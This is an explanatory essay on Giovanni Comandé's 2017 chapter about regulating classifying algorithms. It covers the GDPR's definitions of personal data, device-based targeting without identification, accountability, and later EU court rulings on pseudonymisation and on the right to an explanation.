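# Giovanni Comandé's "Regulating Algorithms' Regulation?" on ethical and legal principles for algorithms

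## The chapter, its author and the law of 2017

*Regulating Algorithms' Regulation?* by Giovanni Comandé (2017) is a book chapter about the legal and ethical rules that should govern algorithms that sort people into classes. Companies use such algorithms to decide which advertisement to show, what price to ask or whether to lend. In Europe, one of the main legal checks on this practice is data protection law, which regulates the use of information about identifiable people. Comandé thinks this check often fails. A company can treat someone as a bad borrower because a few characteristics fit a statistical pattern, and if it never finds out who the person is, the law may not apply. He calls a society that relies on such sorting the "classifying society". He wants the law to protect "anonymities", the clusters of characteristics that fit the pattern, as well as identities.

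Comandé specialises in private law, and most of his work deals with liability. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's biography, *Giovanni Comande*, describes him as professor of comparative private law at the school, which is in Pisa, and founder of its law laboratory, LIDER-Lab. In his curriculum vitae, Comandé (2024) dates the chair to 2002 and lists many publications on personal injury and medical liability. He published on the automated processing of personal data in 1993, and from 2001 to 2003 he sat on the government committee that drafted Italy's consolidated privacy statute. He later combined liability and data protection in a commentary on the statute's article about damage from data processing. Two years after the chapter on algorithms, he published another on who should answer for harm done by AI, *Multilayered (Accountable) Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Comandé, 2019). The computer-science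 bibliography page *Giovanni Comandè* also lists a 2025 conference paper on using language models to support GDPR compliance in online privacy policies. His background shows in the 2017 chapter, which treats algorithms largely as a problem between private parties, one of whom knows far more than the other.

### The book and its preface

The chapter appeared in *Transparent Data Mining for Big and Small Data* (Cerquitelli, Quercia and Pasquale, 2017), a volume in Springer's series Studies in Big Data. Tania Cerquitelli worked in computer engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, Daniele Quercia at Bell Laboratories in Cambridge and Frank Pasquale at the University of Maryland's law school. Springer released the e-book on 9 May 2017. Sant'Anna's record of the chapter gives the book's title as "Towards glass-box data mining for Big and Small Data", and the book spells the chapter author's name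 both Comandé and Comandè.

In the preface, Cerquitelli and colleagues complain that algorithms affect people's lives while their workings stay hidden. They divide the remedies into three parts of three chapters each. Part I is about transparency and includes a Princeton project that monitors thousands of websites to find out how they collect and use visitors' data. Part II is technical, with chapters on measuring how much each input influences an algorithm's output, training rules that people can read, and surveying ways to picture what goes on inside neural networks. Part III is about regulation, and the editors follow the data through three steps. First, people release data, and Luke Hutton and Tristan Henderson propose better ways of obtaining their consent. Then companies build models from the data. Finally, the models produce decisions, the step that concerns the campaigning organisation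 AlgorithmWatch.

The editors include Comandé's chapter as the middle step because a model is not personal data in the strict legal sense, even when a company has built it from private data. They present the chapter as a way of extending privacy protection to models. This is fair but shifts the emphasis a little. Comandé mostly wants to protect the match between a model and the data that somebody's phone or laptop produces, because that is where the model affects a person.

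### From data to a model, and back to a person

Here, a model is a statistical pattern that an algorithm builds from data and then applies to new cases. Comandé also calls this a "profile".

An invented online bookshop has records of 50,000 past visits. Each record holds the hour, the type of device, the pages the visitor opened and whether a sale followed. An algorithm searches the records for combinations that go with sales. It finds that 2,000 of the visits came from a phone after ten in the evening and included the page for walking maps, and that 240 of these, or 12%, ended in a sale, compared with 2% of all visits. The shop could now delete every record and keep a single line, "late, phone, maps, 12%", which is a crude model.

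Applying the model takes far less data than building it did. A new visitor arrives at half past eleven, on a phone, and opens the maps page. The shop's software finds three matches, rates the visit as six times more likely than average to end in a sale, and puts the expensive edition at the top of the screen. It doesn't require the visitor's name, and the visitor need not have contributed to any of the 50,000 records. The software also contains no explanation of why people who browse late on their phones buy walking maps, and it works just as well without one. This is what Comandé means by "non-causal" analysis.

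Commercial models may weigh thousands of characteristics, and they keep changing. Each new visit adds a record, whether the prediction was right or wrong, and the 12% rises or falls. The model that classed a customer in the morning may no longer exist by the afternoon, so Comandé concludes that anyone who wants to hold the company to account must first be able to establish which version it was using at the time.

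### What the GDPR did with three kinds of data

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, but the new rules did not apply until May 2018. Comandé accessed his web references in October 2016, so he was judging a text that no court had yet applied.

Nearly everything in the GDPR depends on whether a piece of information is *personal data*, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. People are identifiable if someone could pick them out, even indirectly, and the article's examples of identifiers include names, location data and online identifiers. The bookshop's list of customers and their orders is personal data, so the shop needs a legal ground for using it, may collect only what its stated purpose requires, and has to tell customers what it is doing with their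 data and let them see what it holds.

Now suppose that the shop replaces each name with a number and locks the list linking numbers to names in a separate system. The data are now *pseudonymised*, which means that nobody can tie them to a customer without additional information that the shop keeps apart. The 1995 directive did not define pseudonymisation. The GDPR defines it and treats it as a safeguard, which under Article 6 can count in favour of a company that wants to reuse data for a new purpose. But the law still applies to pseudonymised data. According to recital 26, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, data still concern an identifiable person if someone could use the additional information to link them back to that person.

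*Anonymous* data fall outside the GDPR. The test, also in recital 26, is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The bookshop's one-line model is clearly anonymous, since "late, phone, maps, 12%" is not about anybody in particular. The editors' remark that models are not personal data rests on this rule.

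Comandé uses these categories more loosely than the regulation does. He writes of "pseudo-anonymised" data, often side by side with anonymous data, and regards the notion as the key to bypassing data protection entirely. That goes too far for a company that still holds the list of names, because its pseudonymised records remain personal data. His claim is more plausible for data that never had a name attached, such as the technical traces a device leaves when it connects to a website. Even there, Article 4 mentions online identifiers, which leaves companies less room to avoid data protection than he suggests. He adds that the GDPR might make matters worse by legitimising the whole classifying society. He does not argue this serious charge against a brand-new law, saying that he cannot deal with it in the chapter and pointing to Article 6 in a footnote.

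### Aims and scope

Comandé sets out to frame the main legal and ethical issues that algorithms raise in the digital economy and in public and private surveillance, and to set the basic principles that should govern them worldwide. He also calls for new uses of algorithms in the public interest, such as pharmacovigilance (monitoring medicines for harmful effects), and for uses that would help individuals govern their own data.

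The framing takes up most of the text. The principles are harder to find because Comandé never lists them, despite the promise in the title. They are scattered through the text, and include the ideas that the power to classify should bring duties as well as rights and that companies should gather only the data they need. Drug safety gets the least attention. It comes up again only once, briefly, alongside public alerts in natural disasters, as an example of a system in which people may want to take part by sharing data. The reference list includes studies that used mobile phone data to follow population movements after an earthquake in Haiti and to study the spread of malaria, so Comandé had material for a fuller treatment.

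Comandé nonetheless states that the benefits of big data are not in question, and he warns against fearing the technology unduly as much as against ignoring the problem. He also argues that data protection can be a key to development, though businesses often see it as an obstacle. He relies here on a 2015 opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Supervisor had also described a "critical window" in which Europe could still build its values into digital systems before everyone adopted those systems, and Comandé shares that urgency.

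Comandé calls his claim about development bold, and his support for it is thin. His best argument, later in the chapter, is that better protection would be good for markets because people lose trust and buy less when they cannot tell what they are agreeing to. He gives no figures for this effect. He also reports that economists disagree, with some holding that markets work better when customers disclose information and others that data protection raises social welfare.

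The chapter is a legal argument built on existing literature. Comandé ran no experiments, collected no data and audited no companies, and he takes his examples of what companies do from newspapers, law reviews and official reports. This is normal for legal scholarship, but several of his premises are factual and need support from other people's measurements. One example is his claim that companies have little need to identify the people they target.

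Comandé writes mainly about private companies. He sets aside the use of algorithms by public authorities for public goals, where he concedes that openness can defeat the purpose. A tax office that published its criteria for choosing whom to inspect, for example, would be telling people how to avoid inspection. His examples still include state surveillance, such as spying by the US National Security Agency. Much of the American literature he draws on concerns the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government, but he wants rules that could bind a company in any country. He is therefore interested in consumer, contract, competition and liability law, which already govern dealings between a business and its customers.

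### The argument in six steps

Comandé does not number his steps, and he repeats some of them several times in different words. In order, the argument runs like this:

1. Companies build models from large stores of data, much of it about other people or about devices. The models work by statistical association and offer no account of causes.
2. To apply a model to someone, a company needs only a few matching characteristics, which a phone or laptop will often give away. It does not need to know whose they are.
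3. Data protection law covers only information about identified or identifiable people. A company that steers clear of identity can therefore act on people beyond the law's reach, and the GDPR does not close the gap.
4. The person behind the data feels the effects all the same, in prices, in advertising and in a narrower range of choices. Some of these effects come from plain mistakes. Since people seldom learn that the model exists, they cannot contest it.
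5. The usual defences do not help. Anonymisation hides an identity that the company was not looking for, and consent notices presuppose readers whom they do not have.
6. The law should therefore protect anonymities as well as identities, through a mixture of reinterpreted law, technology for individuals, new property-like rights and ethics in the design of algorithms.

Comandé's argument depends mostly on the claim that companies can avoid the law by not identifying people. Even if the harms are exactly as he describes them, his conclusion might not follow. If a phone's identifier is enough to make its owner identifiable, the GDPR already covers many of the practices he has in mind, and the problem with them is weak enforcement. He himself notes that the older rule against collecting unnecessary data had little effect on business practice, partly because authorities so rarely enforced it.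 A regulator who accepted that diagnosis would ask for more inspectors and larger fines before creating a new object of legal protection.

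## Targeting people without identifying them

Comandé's claim that companies can act on people without identifying them is mostly right about the facts, but his reading of the law was too broad in 2017. A 2025 judgment has since given part of that reading some support.

The few characteristics that a model needs for a match can belong to a thing, such as a phone. A phone has a unique identification number, as do its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth antennas. A company that collects these numbers can recognise the phone again even if the owner has disabled cookies, the small files that websites store to recognise returning visitors. Comandé calls such information "things' data". In his view, a company that uses only things' data handles no personal data in the legal sense and does not have to notify anyone. The phone's owner still receives the resulting advertisement or price.

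Advertising companies describe their own business in much the same way, at least to their clients. Kemp (2022), in *A Rose by Any Other Unique Identifier*, found that these firms tell consumers in privacy policies that the data are "anonymous" or do not personally identify them, but tell advertisers that they can track and influence millions of individual consumers without a name or email address, in some cases even after a consumer has opted out. The firms may exaggerate how well the targeting works to win clients, but their claims are good evidence that they do not think they need names.

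### The driver's phone

In Comandé's main example, an invented driver travels at night every week through an area where prostitutes work, for reasons unrelated to sex. Traffic there is slow, so the car stops and starts much as it would if the driver were trying to pick somebody up. A phone in the car reveals this movement, which fits the model of a sex addict. When the phone later connects to the web, a company recognises one of the phone's antennas and sends it advertisements for pornography, dating sites, sexual enhancement drugs and remedies for sexually transmitted diseases.

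In Comandé's story, nobody looks up who owns the car or the phone. If the model requires a gender, he suggests, it can be inferred from a pink back cover on the phone. He thinks a group of things can be an even better target than a person. A phone, wallet and laptop that spend every night in the same place reveal where their owner lives. If the laptop is used differently there at certain hours, a partner or child is probably using it, and the company can change the advertisements accordingly.

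Comandé compares the company with a police officer who notices the same driver in the area week after week and decides to make a routine check. The officer has made the same mistake as the company, but the check may well correct it, whereas the driver never gets to explain anything to the company. The advertisements appear while a spouse or child is looking at the screen, and neither deleting cookies nor searching anonymously gets rid of them. Search results on the phone also become less useful. Comandé doubts that the driver could easily claim an invasion of privacy, and says the company could arguably protect its mistaken conclusion as a trade secret.

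The example illustrates the harm well, but it is a rather poor illustration of a gap in the law. To learn that the phone passes through every week, the company has to recognise the same phone each time and keep a history of its movements, which amounts to a file on one person's habits. If the file also shows where the phone is at night, finding the owner's name is not hard. The bookshop in the previous section supports Comandé's argument better, because it can classify a visitor on three characteristics during one visit and then keep no record of it. He treats the two situations as the same, though the law applies much more clearly to tracking the driver's phone.

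### Errors, small stigmas and the pressure to conform

Comandé tentatively sorts the problems by forms of the verb "classify". Whether something is *classifiable* is a question about legal and ethical limits, which the public has noticed mainly through scandals such as mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. To *misclassify* is to make an error, as with the driver. He points out that errors can strengthen the system, since a company that learns of a wrong match can use it to refine the model. To *overclassify* is to classify too much, and to *pre-classify* is to classify too early, in ways that limit people's autonomy. He covers these two in a single sentence and gives no example to distinguish them.

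Discrimination law protects people against unequal treatment on listed grounds such as race or gender. Models can also sort people by a passing mood or the neighbourhood they are walking through, which no statute lists. Comandé calls this "arbitrariness-by-algorithm" and thinks it should worry us even more than discrimination that is already illegal. It results in "micro-stigmas", judgements so small and scattered that the people affected are unlikely ever to organise against them.

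The claim that the arbitrary cases are more pressing is hard to accept. A bank that turns down borrowers because of their race does far more damage than a shop that guesses a customer's mood. Comandé also gives no test for telling a harmful arbitrary distinction from a harmless one, which a law against micro-stigmas would need.

Comandé's preferred example of a micro-stigma is the belief that people who use Apple products are rich. He writes that companies advertise higher prices to Mac users, citing Dana Mattioli's 2012 *Wall Street Journal* report, *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels*. Orbitz, a travel website, had found that Mac users spent up to 30% more a night on hotels, and it was experimenting with showing them different and sometimes costlier options. It denied charging different users different prices for the same room. Comandé therefore overstates his source, which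 is not evidence that Mac users paid more for the same thing. Steering does fit his worry about a narrower range of choices, since visitors have no way of knowing that the list would look different on another computer.

Comandé also thinks that classification makes people more alike, and he distinguishes this from the effect of surveillance. People who know they may be watched censor themselves. They might avoid an online discussion group on alcoholism, for example, in case their membership becomes known. Classification can influence people even when they are unaware of it. A company predicts what they will want and shows them that, they choose from what they see, and their choices confirm the prediction. Comandé fears that over time this removes "the right to be divergent".

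Comandé's claim that classification produces conformity is plausible, but he offers no measurements of the effect, and one of his own examples suggests the opposite. If many of someone's friends have bought a book, he writes, a company may class that person as a likely buyer and advertise a higher price. The higher price would make the person less likely to buy the book as their friends did. Whether classification produces conformity therefore depends on whether the company uses its prediction to charge eager customers more or to sell more copies.

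### Whether a phone's identifier is personal data

The legal premise is hard to reconcile with the definition that Comandé himself quotes, because the driver's phone supplies two of the identifiers listed in Article 4, location data and an online identifier. Recital 26 also lists "singling out" among the means of identification that courts and regulators should take into account. But because the recital treats singling out as a way of identifying someone, a company could argue that it has singled out a phone without knowing who owns it.

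That reply was already familiar when Comandé wrote. *Singling out people without knowing their names* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2016) discussed it in the context of behavioural targeting, which means tracking what people do online to choose advertisements for them. Many companies that did this maintained that they processed no personal data if they tied no names to their records. European data protection authorities took the view that a company processes personal data if it uses the data to single out a person, even without a name.

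Zuiderveen Borgesius sides with the authorities. He argues that companies can often add a name to nameless data, so the promise not to do so is weak protection. In his view, a name is also only one of several identifiers, and not the most practical one for targeting advertisements. Most of the privacy risks remain even if a company doesn't have the name. He adds that data protection law is meant to protect privacy and fairness, and a narrow definition would leave out a practice that threatens both.

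Zuiderveen Borgesius and Comandé largely agree on the facts, including that names hardly matter to advertisers, but they draw opposite legal conclusions. Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that the law should treat data as personal even without names, whereas Comandé concludes that the law is no longer effective and must protect something new. Comandé cites the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the European data protection authorities, to support his statement that the law does not regard the person behind anonymous data as a target. But the Working Party took the broader view of personal data. Its view did not bind the courts, so the question was still open in 2017, but Comandé wrote as if it had been settled in the companies' favour.

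He also leaves out the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information from it, whether or not the information is personal data. A company that read the identifiers on the driver's phone without consent could break this rule even if it never identified the driver.

### EDPS v SRB

Comandé's other legal claim, that pseudonymised data are the key to escaping data protection, has held up better. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU decided a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation.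 It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several respondents complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

The Supervisor agreed with them, the EU's General Court annulled the Supervisor's decision, and the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The case concerned the data protection regulation for the EU's own institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the safeguards prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments and knew who had written them. Whether Deloitte could later identify those people did not affect that duty.

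A company that collects data under people's names could pseudonymise the data and pass it to a second company, which builds a model without being able to identify anyone. Under the ruling, the second company may now be outside data protection law, as Comandé predicted, but the first is still covered and has to tell people who will receive their data. This gives people at least a chance to learn that the model-builder exists, which Comandé thought they would seldom get.

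Commentators disagree about how much the Court changed. The title of Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes the ruling as relative, meaning that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The digital rights network EDRi argues nearly the opposite in *When data relate to us*, where it says that data are personal whenever they describe or affect someone, and that pseudonymisation does not take them out of the GDPR. Chiara's reading is closer to what the Court held about recipients. Neither reading settles the driver's case, because Deloitte was valuing the effects of a bank's failure and had no interest in recognising individual shareholders or sending them anything. The Court did not have to decide whether a company that acts on one particular phone, week after week, has identified its owner.

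### The proposal to change the definition

Two months later the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws, would add three sentences to Article 4 of the GDPR, as Millendorf reported in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the new wording, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could or a later recipient might. The Commission said it was taking account of the ruling in the SRB case, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

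This wording would bring the law closer to having the gap that Comandé described in 2017. A company that recognised a phone but could not name its owner would have a better argument that the data were not personal in its hands. EDRi warns that companies could escape the law by claiming that they cannot re-identify anyone. That slightly overstates the risk, since a regulator could still examine the claim, but it would first have to find out what each company was able to do.

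National governments did not want the change. A compromise text in February 2026 removed the new definition, and in October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing one and adds standards for pseudonymisation. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's data protection authorities had also objected. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that the Commission's version would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The 2016 definition remains in force because the institutions cannot start negotiating until the European Parliament has its own position. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its work because of divisions within the European People's Party,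 Parliament's largest group.

The Council's position partly weakens Comandé's case for a new object of protection. Under it, the law would still cover the driver's phone, but not a company that keeps no identifier and sorts visitors by what they do in a single session.

### What earlier scholars had already written

Comandé says the literature had failed to address the irrelevance of identity. He contradicts this a few pages later, when he accurately credits the literature with showing that companies can manipulate people's surroundings without fully identifying them.

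Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum had made this argument in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). Anonymity used to be valuable, they wrote, because it put people out of reach. A company that recognises a browser or a phone can reach its owner without a name, so removing names no longer has that effect. They also described a "tyranny of the minority". If a small number of people disclose something about themselves, a company can learn which visible traits go with it and infer the same about everyone else who has those traits. This supports Comandé's premise that a model built on other people's data can be applied to someone who never contributed any.

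Work on group privacy is older still. In 1999 the Dutch philosopher Anton Vedder argued that data mining could harm people through generalisations about groups, even when nobody could trace the data back to an individual. Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot edited a volume on the subject, *Group Privacy*, published in 2017, the same year as Comandé's chapter. Floridi argued that groups themselves can have a right to privacy, because those who analyse data are often interested in a type of person rather than any one member of the group.

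Group rights raise a practical problem that Comandé's proposal partly avoids. People who browse for maps late at night on their phones do not know that they form a group. They have no spokesman, and the group may disappear when the company updates its model. An anonymity belongs to one person or device, so somebody could bring a claim. Comandé does not explain how this person would find out about the match or prove it. His contribution is therefore narrower than he suggests. Others had noticed that targeting works without identity, and he added the idea that the law should protect the match itself, with help from consumer and contract law.

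### Reasonable inferences and data close to health

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They would regulate only the high-risk inferences that companies draw about people. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a person's reputation, is hard to verify, and is used for important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant to the decision, and show that its data and methods are statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

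In the driver's case, this proposal is much more precise than a general duty to protect anonymities. The company would have to justify inferring sexual habits from slow night-time driving, and it would probably struggle, since the same pattern fits anyone who works a late shift nearby. But the proposal covers only important decisions. An embarrassing advertisement may not count as one, and a list of more expensive hotels almost certainly would not. Wachter and Mittelstadt also base their right on data protection law, so it would be of little use against the kind of company Comandé has in mind, which has managed to stay outside that law.

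Comandé also wrote about inferences in an article with Gianclaudio Malgieri, *Sensitive-by-distance* (2017). The GDPR gives extra protection to a fixed list of sensitive data, including data about health. Malgieri and Comandé argue that a fixed list does not work well once algorithms can infer an illness from ordinary records. They call such records "quasi-health data". For example, a year of supermarket receipts may suggest that a shopper has diabetes.

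Their solution is to treat sensitivity as a matter of degree. It depends partly on what the data are about and partly on "computational distance", roughly how much processing and additional information someone would need to infer a health condition from the data. This distance shrinks as technology improves and companies combine more sources, so a record that was harmless when a shop collected it can later become sensitive even if the record itself hasn't changed.

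Like the chapter, the article deals with what a company can do with data, however the data are classified. But it stays within data protection law, covering how strongly personal data should be protected and leaving out data that are not personal. The courts have moved some way towards the article's position. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a probable link to a customer's health is enough to make order details health data. The ruling covers the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicines need no prescription and may be for somebody else.

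## Accountability and transparency

People who want to challenge a classification need to know how the company reached it, whether or not the data count as personal. Comandé addresses this problem with two terms, which he defines in footnotes. *Accountability* means that agents have an ethical and sometimes legal duty to answer for their actions, wrongdoing or mistakes. *Transparency* is the tool that makes actual accountability possible, so on this view disclosure has no value in itself.

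Comandé does not keep to these definitions later in the chapter, where he merges the two ideas by describing transparency as "intended both as accountability and as disclosure to customers". The footnotes are more useful because they let us test any disclosure rule by asking whether the information helps someone hold the company to account.

### Establishing which model the company used

Comandé thinks accountability requires the technical and legal ability to establish with certainty which model a company was using at any given moment, even as its models change. He says the technical ability already exists but cites no source for this.

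Comandé is surely right about the bookshop, since it could save a dated copy of its one-line model whenever the line changes. But if a model has thousands of weights that shift after every visit, the company would have to save copies at intervals and log each update in between. It would also need a record of what it knew about the customer at the time, because the same model gives different results for different people. Comandé mentions only the profile.

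Keeping those records conflicts with another of Comandé's principles, that companies should collect only the data they need. The conflict is sharpest for anonymities. A shop that keeps no identifiers could have a perfect log of its decisions and still be unable to find the entry for a person who complains. It could avoid this by giving each visitor a reference number to quote later, but Comandé does not discuss the problem.

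### Readable models and readable results

Comandé calls a data-mining process *interpretable* if someone can translate it into language humans understand. A process that weighs thousands of variables may not be interpretable, and then nobody can explain why it singled out a particular phone. He thinks interpretable processes are more accountable and transparent but cost more. He gives no figures for the cost and refers readers to the legal scholar Tal Zarsky.

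*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds of model that people can readily understand. The bookshop's model, a simple rule, is one of these. The survey also distinguishes understanding a whole model from understanding the reasons for one decision, which is often easier.

Comandé's fallback is close to this second kind of understanding. Where people cannot read the model, he wants them to be able to read at least its results. He does not say what makes a result readable. Visitors can read the label "high buying interest" without learning why they received it. If he means that companies should give reasons, those reasons must also be true to the model, which Guidotti and colleagues call *fidelity*. Software can attach a simple reason to a complicated model's output that is easy to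 follow but wrong.

A readable process allows a person to intervene but does not require it. Comandé calls this a "double-edged sword" because the person may remove or add bias by changing which factors count. Bias can also enter earlier, when an analyst chooses the data and sets the terms of the search, and machine learning may then spread it.

Readable models can also sort people unfairly. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no information about ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and places of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. In response to such risks, Comandé calls for legal and ethical protocols to govern both the people who design and revise algorithms and the automatic generation of models. He wants the protocols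 to rest on values shared across countries, because companies use algorithms across jurisdictions.

### Probability and error rates

A match with a model shows only that something is probable. Comandé hopes that readable processes will lead people back to looking for causes, so that someone could remove the stigma attached to the driver's phone. An example in the survey by Guidotti and colleagues gives this hope some support. A classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Seeing the rule showed that the classifier was relying on the wrong thing, though it did not reveal what makes an animal a wolf.

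Comandé also wants people to check how many cases a model flags wrongly and, afterwards, how many it misses. He gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows why the check matters. Suppose a company scans 100,000 phones for owners with a trait that 1% of them have. If its model catches 90% of these owners and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 900 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, and misses 100.

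| Invented figures | Owner has the trait | Owner does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flags the phone | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Model does not flag it | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The company could truthfully say that its model classifies about 95% of phones correctly, but only 15% of the phones it flags belong to someone with the trait. People without the trait are so numerous that a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

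An advertiser might be very happy with this model, because a flagged owner is 15 times as likely as the average owner to have the trait, and showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little. A bank could not defend using the same model to refuse loans. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how the company uses the result, and Comandé sets no threshold.

Comandé also ties checking a model for errors too closely to understanding how it works. Anyone with access to a model can measure its errors by running it on cases where the right answer is known, but those answers are hard to get. A company that looks for sex addicts to target with advertisements has no list of real ones to compare with its guesses, and compiling one would be a worse intrusion than the advertisements.

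Lenders are better placed, because they can see whether borrowers repay, although they never learn how the people they rejected would have behaved. Even so, credit scores can disagree widely. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three major US credit bureaus. This disagreement gives a regulator good reason to ask for a measure of error, which the 29% figure does not provide.

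### Secrecy and pooled evidence

Comandé accepts that openness can defeat a system's purpose, as publishing the tax office's inspection criteria would. In the private dealings he cares about, a more common obstacle to openness is trade secrecy, which companies usually rely on to protect their models. He quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's complaint that nobody can challenge credit scores because the algorithms are "zealously guarded trade secrets".

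When algorithms are kept secret, Comandé thinks only a technological and cooperative approach can help. Users could share their experiences and computing power to "reverse engineer" an algorithm's outputs and detect biased results. For example, 500 volunteers could search a travel website for a room in the same city on the same night, half of them on Macs and half on other computers. If the Mac users kept seeing more expensive hotels at the top of their results, the volunteers would have evidence that the site was steering Mac users toward those hotels, without seeing the code.

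The volunteers would have to compare carefully, because Mac users may also live in different places or have different search histories, and the website could be responding to those. The result would go out of date when the model changed. But the method works whether or not the data are personal, so it suits anonymities better than most legal remedies do.

Comandé also notes in a footnote that websites' terms may forbid automated auditing, and that some countries enforce such terms. He suggests running the audits where they are legal and passing on the findings, or relying on human volunteers, which might be lawful even where bots are not. This is one of the most practical ideas in the chapter, and it deserved a fuller discussion than a sentence and a footnote.

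### Who cites the chapter

In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues cite the chapter once, together with two other works, as evidence that legal scholars disagree about the GDPR's clauses on automated decisions. The chapter is a strange source for that point because Comandé barely mentions the clauses. He notes in one footnote that the EU has specific rules on automation and that some authors think automation as such needs no closer scrutiny, but he never sets out what the rules require. Guidotti and colleagues, who worked in Pisa as he did, may have been thinking of an article on this subject that he had published with Gianclaudio Malgieri a few months earlier.

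One later work cites the chapter but does not engage with its argument. A search for the chapter's title on the preprint server arXiv finds no others, though such a search misses most legal scholarship.

The article with Malgieri was better received. The Sant'Anna School's announcement, *Algorithmic Transparency in view of new Data Protection Regulation*, reports 2,100 downloads and citations by academics at Oxford, Yale and Harvard, but confuses the article's subject with data portability. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, lists the article among the main works on the "controversial right to an explanation". Comandé returned to the subject in *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025), which maps what lawyers and computer scientists each want from an explanation of a machine-learning model.

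### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make them if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which helps courts interpret the regulation but doesn't itself create duties.

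*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concludes that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a particular decision, only to limited information about how a system works in general. On this reading, a lender could comply by telling a rejected applicant that it considers income, age and payment history, without adding that two missed payments in March had decided the outcome.

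Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had similar doubts. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they called the articles and the recital a "strange mishmash" that could not firmly establish a right to explanation, and warned that countries might interpret them differently. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles conceded that no single provision is called a right to explanation, but denied that the right was "illusory". They based it on Articles 13 to 15, and argued that the information these articles require must at least enable people to exercise their other rights.

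Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, took the same position but went further. They pointed out that people often do not know about the algorithms that affect them and could not understand them if they did. Sometimes even the company using an algorithm cannot understand it, so publishing the code would not be enough. They proposed a standard of *legibility*, under which people can both see and understand how an automated decision is made, including how the algorithm works and how the company uses it.

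They also read Article 22 broadly. A company could not escape it by having an employee approve every result without looking, and "significant effects" could include manipulative marketing and price discrimination. Trade secrets might limit what people could see, but data protection should generally outweigh them. This reading of "significant effects" matters most for the problems in Comandé's chapter, where the typical injury is a worse price or a narrower choice. But like the rest of Article 22, it helps only people whose personal data the company has used.

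The wording supports the sceptics, since the legislators put "explanation" in the recital and left it out of the article. But it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so the purpose of the law supports their opponents. The history also slightly favours the opponents. As Cotogni (2024) recounts in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making*, the 1995 directive already gave people access to the logic of automated decisions. The GDPR added the word "meaningful" and the right to contest.

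### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice settled the central question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it cited trade secrecy and gave her very little information. That information indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had used to refuse her.

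The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must explain the decision even if the system is complex.

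This is close to what Malgieri and Comandé meant by legibility. The Court's reasoning is closest to Selbst and Powles's, since it also relied on what people need to use their right to contest a decision.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the sceptics Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. A rejected applicant might learn, for instance, that the lender would have accepted an income €3,000 higher. The Court of Justice partly supported this proposal, saying that a national court could find this kind of information sufficient for a credit profile.

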